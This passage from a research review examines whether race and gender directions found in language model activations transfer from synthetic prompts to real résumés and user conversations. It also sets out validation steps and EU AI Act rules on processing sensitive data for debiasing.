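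Keita and colleagues also show why a name may be too narrow a cue. Besides names and pronouns, they varied how the résumé described the candidate, for example as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female ones. All five models estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Where names, honorifics and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Removing a gender direction computed from names might therefore remove the part of the gap due to names but leave the part due to descriptions like "empathetic". Nobody has tested this, although the materials would make it straightforward.

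The gender favoured here is the opposite of the one favoured in Karvonen and Marks. Since salary estimates and interview decisions can favour different groups, a direction that equalises interview decisions needs a new test before anyone uses it for salary estimates.

### Why one transfer worked and the other didn't

The studies differ in so many ways, including what they measure, that no single comparison can explain their results. Nguyen and Tan's bias score counts every profile on which the four groups get different decisions, including differences that cancel out across profiles. Karvonen and Marks report only the gap between two groups' overall rates. The transfer from admissions to hiring looks excellent on that measure, with the gap between White and Black applicants falling from 9.75 points to 0.75, but removing a random subspace also reduced the gap to 1.75.

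**Where the edit happens.** Nguyen and Tan edit only the last token at one layer, which was layer 11 of 18 in the transfer tests. This leaves the name's own tokens unchanged, so later layers can copy information about the name back to the last token. Karvonen and Marks edit every token at every layer, including the name's, which leaves far fewer ways for that information to bypass the edit. By the last token, a model has also begun to combine the name with the qualifications and the expected form of the answer, so a subspace found there may be more specific to one prompt than a direction averaged over all tokens of many prompts.

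Removing a random 500-dimensional subspace, the size of Gemma's race subspace, removes about 24% of the squared length of an activation in Gemma 2B, while removing a single random direction removes about 0.05%. The larger edit is much more likely to affect how the model represents qualifications, or whatever makes it output "Yes" at all. This would explain why so many of the edits in Gemma led to mass rejection. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better, though these required more training examples.

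Averaging and affine editing both give all applicants the same value along the edited direction, but they choose that value differently. Suppose the two groups average 10 and 12 along a direction in the synthetic prompts, and 15 and 17 in the résumés. Affine editing with the synthetic midpoint sets all applicants to 11. This removes the gap but moves all applicants by about 5 in the same direction, which could make the model more lenient or more strict. Averaging over the résumés would set them to 16 and avoid this shift, so on this point averaging seems the better method for transfer. Such a mismatch could explain the jump in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate. A researcher can test this by recomputing the midpoint from unlabelled résumés and seeing whether the jump goes away.

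**Model size.** Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion. Larger models may represent race more consistently across prompts, but a direction computed from synthetic text can also change a small model's decisions on real résumés. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* computed an expertise direction from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", then applied it at the last token in a modified version of the same 111-résumé task. Adding the direction raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

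This transfer worked despite the small model and the single token, but adding a direction is less demanding than removing one. In Llama-3 8B, the expertise direction worked for steering on the new task but not for reading. Subtracting it cut hiring from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet the candidates the model rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted.

I can't guess this reliably, but it is easy to test. Applying the all-layer affine edit to Gemma 2B on the original admissions and hiring prompts would separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Varying the number of layers, the number of dimensions and the inserted value one at a time would then show which of them matters.

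### Reducing bias without isolating race

Nguyen and Tan offer an explanation that could reconcile the two studies. An edit can reduce bias by disturbing only part of what the model encodes about race, while a successful interchange has to carry over one applicant's race exactly and nothing else. A direction could therefore be good enough to reduce bias but fail at interchange.

Suppose, for example, that a model adds a race number to a qualifications number and accepts applicants with a high total. White applicants are 2 higher on the race number. The researcher's direction is (0.8, 0.6), so it mixes race with qualifications.

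Setting everyone to the same value along this mixed direction changes the difference between equally qualified White and Black applicants from (2, 0) to (0.72, −0.96). The difference in their totals falls from 2 to −0.24, so the bias is almost gone. But the same direction fails badly at interchange. In an interchange between two White applicants, the target's total should not change, because their race is the same. If the source is 5 lower on qualifications, however, it is 3 lower along the mixed direction, so the target moves by −3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−2.4, −1.8) and its total drops by 4.2.

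The results from Gemma partly fit this account. The hiring subspace performed close to random at interchange on admissions, but it still lowered the admissions bias score from 11.91 to 8.32. Random subspaces and averaging all activations also worked in some settings, which suggests that crude edits can reduce bias. But the account doesn't explain why even the easier task, reducing bias, failed on the bulleted list. Karvonen and Marks's directions have not been tested by interchange, so it's unclear whether they isolate race.

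In the example, the edit also leaves the model almost unable to distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. Two applicants of the same race who differ by 5 in qualifications differ by only 0.8 in their totals after the edit. This is partly why the model now treats the races nearly equally, and neither bias scores nor average acceptance rates would reveal it. Anyone who uses such an edit should check that the model still prefers better qualified candidates, for instance by removing a degree or several years of experience from a résumé and comparing the effect before and after the edit.

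### Vectors from a bias benchmark

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with a different type of contrast. They computed eight vectors for Mistral 7B from BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes. Each vector came from 300 pairs of texts on one topic, such as age or race. As in the BBQ pairs of Li and colleagues, the two texts in a pair differ only in the answer letter, so the race vector represents less stereotyped answers and doesn't distinguish Black people from White people.

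The team chose the layer and strength on separate BBQ questions and then tested the vectors on new BBQ questions and three other datasets.

| Test | What the model does | Before | With vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, new questions | Picks an answer | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias | Picks an answer or completes a sentence, under prompts designed to elicit bias | 68.5 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | Assigns probabilities to stereotyped and other sentences | 70.6 | 71.6 |
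| MMLU | Answers general knowledge questions | 50.7 | 46.8 |

The scores are averages over topics, and higher is better. The gains shrink from about 13 points to 8 and then to 1 as the tests become less like BBQ, and for religion the StereoSet score fell from 87.6 to 83.5. I would therefore say that the vectors transfer well to similar questions and hardly at all to sentence probabilities, which is more cautious than Siddique and colleagues' conclusion that they transfer effectively to other tasks.

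Like Li's directions, the vectors may partly represent a preference for answers such as "Can't answer". Half of BBQ's questions contain enough information to answer, so scoring the two halves separately would help test this. If the vectors only made the model decline more often, accuracy should rise on the questions that lack enough information and fall on the others.

Still, the vectors compared well with the alternatives. Fine-tuning on the same BBQ data gave better results on StereoSet but cut the MMLU score to 27.3, close to chance on a four-option test. Instructing the model to be fair cut it to 34.4.

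### Base models, tuned models and newer models

A direction may also have to carry over from one version of a model to the next. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared the hiring decisions of ten base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. The models chose between two synthetic candidates with different qualifications and a stated race, gender and disability status, across 177 occupations.

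Across all 20 instruction-tuned models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others. In the matched pairs, tuning increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the disability penalty by 152%. These results support Karvonen and Marks's finding that current models tend to favour Black and female candidates, and suggest that this tendency comes from the later stages of training.

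Tuning also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%, so the change is less specific to demographics than the percentages make it look. Base models barely responded to either qualifications or demographics. Relative to the effect of a year of education in the same models, being Black was worth about 0.9 years in the base models and 1.0 years in the tuned ones, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. The base figures are imprecise because the effects are so small, but they suggest that much of the "amplification" arises because base models choose almost at random, while tuned models respond to what is in the résumé.

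Wang and colleagues also changed one stated attribute of a candidate at a time and measured how far this moved Olmo-3-32B's last-token activations towards choosing that candidate. The tuned and base versions hardly differed in early layers, but in later layers tuning shifted the effect of being Black or female upwards and the effect of a disability downwards. A direction computed in a base model might therefore still identify race in the tuned version but affect its decisions differently, especially in late layers. Researchers should recompute the direction after each round of training, or at least repeat the intervention tests.

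Newer models still show some of the bias, though audits differ in how much. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,007 real job postings and fictitious candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured White-associated names by 2.1 points. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

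These gaps are much smaller than the 12 points in Karvonen and Marks, but Gao and colleagues' prompts gave only the company's name, the job title, the location and the date. Prompts without details of company culture produced small gaps in the earlier study too, so their results don't settle whether realistic context still induces large biases in 2026 models. Gao and colleagues also examined only the models' answers, so their audit can't show whether the affine edit would work on those models.

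Of the follow-ups to the résumé experiment, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* is the closest one that examined activations, but it did not replicate the edit. Its models, from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families, had no significant gap in hiring rates for an edit to remove. A proper replication would first need a recent open model and a realistic prompt that together produce a clear gap. It could then apply the synthetic directions and, for comparison, random ones, and report each group's interview rate separately for every instruction.

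## Carrying findings to real users' conversations

A résumé usually has a name at the top, but in a chat the model often has only the user's messages to go on, so a direction computed from contrast pairs has much less to detect. Two studies with the same first author, Vera Neplenbroek of the University of Amsterdam, show how much this matters. Probes detected strong assumptions about users in the 2025 study, which used templated conversations, but rather little in the 2026 study, which used real ones.

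### Stereotyped cues in templated conversations

For the 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations. In each, a simulated user says hello and then asks for advice six times about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The greeting either states the user's demographic group ("I am a 16-year-old") or gives no personal information. The user mentions items that are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical for some group, like miso soup. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B writes the replies.

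This design separates the user's stated identity from the stereotypes associated with it, which Chen and colleagues' role-played conversations mix together. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on the greetings, with an extra class for "no information", and then applied them later in the conversation. The training data therefore didn't include miso soup. If a probe predicts "Asian" after the user mentions miso soup, the activations must share something with those for a user who says they are Asian.

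For Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and no stated identity, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the shares were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked, "What is my race?", the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests were more revealing. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian items, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

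Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what the user had said. When White users talked about another group's stereotypical interests, for example, Gemma's probe predicted that group more often than the one the user had stated. The same happened with non-binary users. Llama was more robust, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

These probes were less reliable because the conversations were quite unlike their training data. Even in neutral conversations, the age probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child", and Gemma's other probes became more random as the conversation went on. The comparison with neutral conversations is therefore better evidence than any single reading. A simpler explanation for the miso soup result is that mentioning the soup activates a general idea of Asian culture, which the probe picks up. A useful control would have the user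 ask what to cook for a neighbour who loves miso soup. If the probe still predicts "Asian", it is responding to the topic and not to an assumption about the user.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the assumptions by adding the probe's weights for a chosen group to the activations. When they steered towards the stated identity, the model gave that group the highest probability by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. The models also mentioned the group more often in their answers. At high steering strengths, though, the answer contained only the group's name, so part of the effect may just come from the edit making that word more likely.

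Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group more often when answering indirect questions, possibly because the training data contrasted greetings that state a group with greetings that don't. The "no information" class would then represent that the user hasn't stated a group, rather than that the model hasn't assumed one. This is a serious limitation for use in real conversations.

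### Probes trained on real conversations

For the 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues used two collections of conversations with users who had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 models. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 people in India and the United States. Neither collection quite reflects ordinary chatbot use, because the participants came from data-labelling platforms, about 60% of the PRISM conversations had to be about values or something controversial, and three quarters of the Community Alignment conversations began with a ready-made prompt.

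The team trained linear probes on the last token of these conversations, at every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on people not in the training data. Because the probes learned from real conversations, their scores measure how readable the attributes are in such conversations, but not whether a probe trained on synthetic pairs would transfer to them, which is a harder test.

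The scores are macro F1. For each group, F1 combines the share of its members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's assignments to that group that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over groups, so small groups count as much as large ones. With all groups included, the best scores were around 0.4. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 0.5, they were around 0.7. Even 0.7 overstates the probes' performance, because many of the pairs leave out the groups in between. In PRISM, for example, the age probe only had to separate people aged 18 to 24 from people over 55. The probes detected English proficiency best, which shows directly in how people write.

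Neplenbroek and colleagues also gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, and asked it to guess each user's demographic group. The table compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
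| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline only for English proficiency and gender. This baseline is demanding for a model that hasn't been told how many PRISM participants are White or under 35, and a model can fall short of it while still extracting some information. The team switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to save computation, so the scores may understate what it can infer. Kimi guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often, and never guessed that a user was 55 or older.

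### Group differences and topic

On average, the models treated groups much alike, as one would expect if they can barely tell who is writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended questions about salaries, government benefits, law, medicine and politics to each conversation, 50 per domain, and compared the answers across groups for Gemma, Llama and Qwen3.6 27B. Many differences were statistically significant but small. Even between the two most different groups, at most about 2.5 of 50 yes-or-no answers differed. Significant salary gaps between groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, but recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

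The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the models' answers best. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. The models were also more likely to recommend seeing a doctor after users discussed pets, and nobody has explained why.

A comparison of pairs of users separates topic from group. The table gives the average difference between two users' salary recommendations from Gemma.

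| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

In PRISM, salary recommendations for two people from the same group discussing the same topic differ by $1,494. Changing the topic adds $173 to $184 to that difference, while changing the group adds only $3 to $14, so most of the variation comes from something else. This may be partly because PRISM's topics are broad, with 22 clusters and a leftover category. With the finer topics of the Community Alignment Dataset, a regression on topic, demographics and linguistic features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations.

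Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that topic acts as a proxy for demographics. For instance, younger users talk more about job searches, and job searches lead to lower salary recommendations. This probably explains some of the group differences but apparently not most of them, since adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic variables by only about 14%. Telling the models to avoid bias based on user characteristics didn't help with salaries or benefits, but it reduced the number of significant differences in political answers from 13 to 1.

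Topic is the obvious confound when computing a direction from real conversations. The Community Alignment Dataset makes it possible to control for topic because the researchers who collected it assigned the ready-made prompts at random. For example, a man and a woman who both got the prompt about cafes in Pondicherry are the closest thing to a contrast pair that real data provides.

### Synthetic training, real conversations

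The most direct transfer test so far comes from the research organisation Transluce. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of the model under study to act as a decoder, which answers questions about the original model's activations, such as what gender the model has inferred for the user. They trained the decoder on synthetic data in which a system prompt revealed something about the user, for example that she is a mother of two, and a question followed whose answer depended on it. The decoder received only the activations from the question, so it could not look up the answer in the system prompt.

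On PRISM conversations, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, while asking Llama directly gave 56%. Linear probes trained on the same synthetic data did worse than a decoder that had seen the same attributes, and Choi and colleagues conclude that such probes transfer poorly to new formats. The comparison is a little unfair to the probes, which received only five tokens of chat formatting from one layer, while the decoder received a whole user message.

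Unlike most studies of users, Choi and colleagues distinguish the user's actual traits from the traits the model infers, which they call its "revealed belief". To measure this belief, they had Llama write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversations where both implied the same gender. The decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders. If a probe classifies a man who loves clothing design as a woman, its answer may still match the model's belief. Accuracy about the user matters most for privacy studies, and accuracy about the model's belief matters most for bias studies, so both are worth reporting.

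However, revealed beliefs are hard to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. They found sufficiently neutral prompts only for gender, and none for the larger Llama 70B.

The 61% and 73% also leave it unclear what the decoder reads. Since it is a language model, it could recover the user's words from the activations and then guess the gender itself. Its guesses would tend to match Llama's because it started as a copy of Llama. A classifier that reads the same messages as text, or a decoder built from a different model, would help test this.

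Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* is a more practical example, though it concerns personal details such as names and addresses rather than demographics. Goodfire, an interpretability company, could not train on private messages from customers of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, so it trained probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Probes on sparse autoencoder features performed considerably better on the real messages than probes on raw activations. Earlier studies had mostly found no such advantage, and Goodfire suggests that the unusually large shift from synthetic to real text may partly explain the difference. Detecting personal details is easier than detecting demographics in one respect, since a phone number appears in the text itself. Sparse autoencoder features would still be worth trying on demographic pairs.

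### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a gender probe scores 0.95 on synthetic conversations and 0.55 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance. The real text may contain little information about gender, the model may not represent the information that is there, or it may represent gender along a different direction from the one found with the synthetic pairs. These explanations require different responses, and the probe's score alone isn't enough to determine which is correct.

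A probe trained on synthetic contrast sets should be compared with a text classifier trained on real conversations labeled with users' self-reported demographics, and with a probe trained on the model's activations for those same conversations. All three should be tested on the same new users.

| Text classifier, real training data | Probe, real training data | Probe, synthetic training data | Likely explanation |
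|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The text reveals little |
| Well above chance | Near chance | Near chance | The model doesn't represent what the text reveals |
| Well above chance | Well above chance | Near chance | The synthetic direction points elsewhere |

**The text reveals little about the user's demographics.** A weak classifier can give the same impression, so a strong model and a few human readers should also try to infer them from the text. If they all fail, improving the probe won't help. Garg's headroom measure needs care here, because the best achievable score on real text could be far below 1.

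How much a text reveals about its writer depends on the kind of text and how much of it there is. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite *Beyond Memorization* (2024), in which Staab, Vero and colleagues found that language models come close to human performance at inferring personal attributes from social media posts. They also cite two 2026 papers in which prompted models did better than chance, one by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues on identifying anonymous users and one by Lee, Kim and colleagues on political alignment. Student essays have proved harder. Zaman and Garimella guessed gender and country fairly well from people's complete ChatGPT histories, so a single conversation may be too short.

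Existing data would allow a test of this. PRISM has about 5 conversations per person and the Community Alignment Dataset about 22. A researcher could average a person's activations over one conversation, then two, then five, and see whether the scores rise. Averaging over several conversations would also be closer to how chatbots with a memory work.

**The model may not represent what the text reveals.** Before concluding this, researchers should try other layers and tokens, and a small neural network as well as a linear probe. The 2026 study's results can't distinguish this explanation from uninformative text, because the study included probes trained on real data but no text classifier trained on the same labels. Kimi's guesses partly substitute for that classifier, and they were also best for English proficiency, which suggests that the text is at least part of the problem.

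**The synthetic direction differs from the real one.** This is quite likely when the synthetic cue differs from what real users provide. Weeber and colleagues found that even names and conversation histories can give different results. A direction computed from names may have little to do with how women write to a chatbot. The cosine similarity between the two directions is a rough check, but the scores on new users matter more.

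A misplaced cutoff can make a probe inaccurate even when its direction is still useful. Suppose women average 2 and men average 4 on the synthetic conversations, so the researcher puts the cutoff at 3. Real conversations are longer, and on those women average 5 and men average 6. The probe now labels nearly everyone male, so its accuracy is close to 50% if the groups are the same size. But men still score higher than women on average, so the direction still carries some information about gender. The researcher can detect this by measuring how often a random man outscores a random woman, and can recover much of the lost accuracy by setting a new cutoff on a separate set of real users.

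### An example from audio

Speech researchers have the same problem. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) compared their results on synthetic speech with real recordings in three ways. They used a speech synthesiser with 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each voice read the same 120 sentences in 10 styles.

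Probes trained on the synthetic voices identified the self-reported gender of people in recorded video calls with 96.2% accuracy, an excellent result. For age, the probes were "within one band" 83% of the time. If these are the same three bands, that is a poor result, because always guessing "middle-aged" would score 100%.

Shamsaie and Modarressi ranked ten speech models by their results on the synthetic voices and again by their results on real speech, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.86 for the disparities affecting particular groups, across 40 combinations of model and group. This is good evidence that the synthetic audit can indicate which models and groups have the largest problems.

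Rank correlations don't show whether the gaps are the right size, though. If every synthetic gap were three times the real one, the correlation would still be 1. The magnitude check should cover this, but both figures it compares come from real speech, and they concern different groups and systems. One is a ratio of 1.78 between the worst and best error rates for different accents, and the other is a ratio of 1.84 between Black and White speakers in an earlier study. A better check would plot each synthetic gap against the real gap for the same model and group, and report the slope.

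All the synthetic voices came from one synthesiser, so how it renders accents could affect the results. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this and recommend using several synthesisers.

### Validating a direction on real users

A study of text can use the same three comparisons, but it can also report accuracy for each group, because overall accuracy can hide that a probe gets most of one group wrong. For example, if a probe correctly labels 760 of 800 male users and 60 of 200 female users, its overall accuracy is 82%, but it mislabels 70% of the women. Always guessing "male" would score 80%. The 78% accuracy in Chen and colleagues' user study was misleading for much the same reason.

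1. **Fix everything that comes from the synthetic data.** Choose the direction, layer and cutoff before looking at any real conversations.

2. **Split the real data by user.** Keep one set for development and one for the final test, as in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which also trains on synthetic text. In that study, GPT-4o labelled the real data and the researchers discarded the unclear cases. Demographic studies shouldn't copy this part. They need self-reports, and the unclear cases are the typical ones.

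3. **Approach real data in stages.** Test on new synthetic conversations, then on synthetic conversations with the length and format of real ones, then on the real ones. Goodfire used an intermediate set of this kind. If the score already collapses there, the format is to blame.

4. **Run the comparisons.** These are the most common group, a text classifier trained on the same synthetic data, and the text classifier and probe trained on real data.

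5. **Report errors for each group.** Give the number of users, the share that the probe labels correctly, and which group it assigns the others to. Do this with the original cutoff and again with one chosen on the development users. Break the results down by combinations such as older women where the numbers allow. They often won't, since PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset have few non-binary, Black, Muslim or widowed participants, and a small group's error rate needs a margin of error calculated over people and not conversations.

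6. **Hold the topic fixed.** Compare users who started from the same prompt. If the probe's advantage disappears, it was reading the topic.

7. **Compare rankings and sizes.** If the synthetic set is for auditing bias, measure the same gaps on real conversations, across several models and groups. Report both the rank correlation and the slope.

8. **Repeat the intervention on real conversations.** With group differences as small as those in the 2026 study, this needs many conversations.

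### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

These steps need data on real people's race, religion or politics, which European data protection law treats as special categories of personal data. Health and sexual orientation are also special categories, but age and gender are not. The original AI Act allowed the use of such data to correct bias only in high-risk systems. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a bank that scores mortgage applicants, which could use the exception, and a dating app, which could not.

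The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, introduced a new rule in *Article 4a*. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article extends the permission to organisations that deploy such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A dating app could therefore qualify now, although the extension doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

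The first condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do the job effectively. An organisation must also record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough. The validation steps above could supply that evidence. If a synthetic audit ranks groups wrongly or misses a gap that appears in real conversations, the organisation has a concrete reason to use real data. But the article sets no threshold for "effectively", and the requirement is somewhat circular, because showing that synthetic data fall short usually takes some real data. Existing collections such as PRISM, whose participants gave informed consent, may help by providing it.

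The other conditions require the organisation to limit reuse of the data, apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, and restrict and document access. It may not share the data with other parties, which seems to rule out sending labelled conversations to an outside auditor. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Later researchers then can't rerun the analysis and may have only the per-group error tables, the direction and the synthetic pairs to check.
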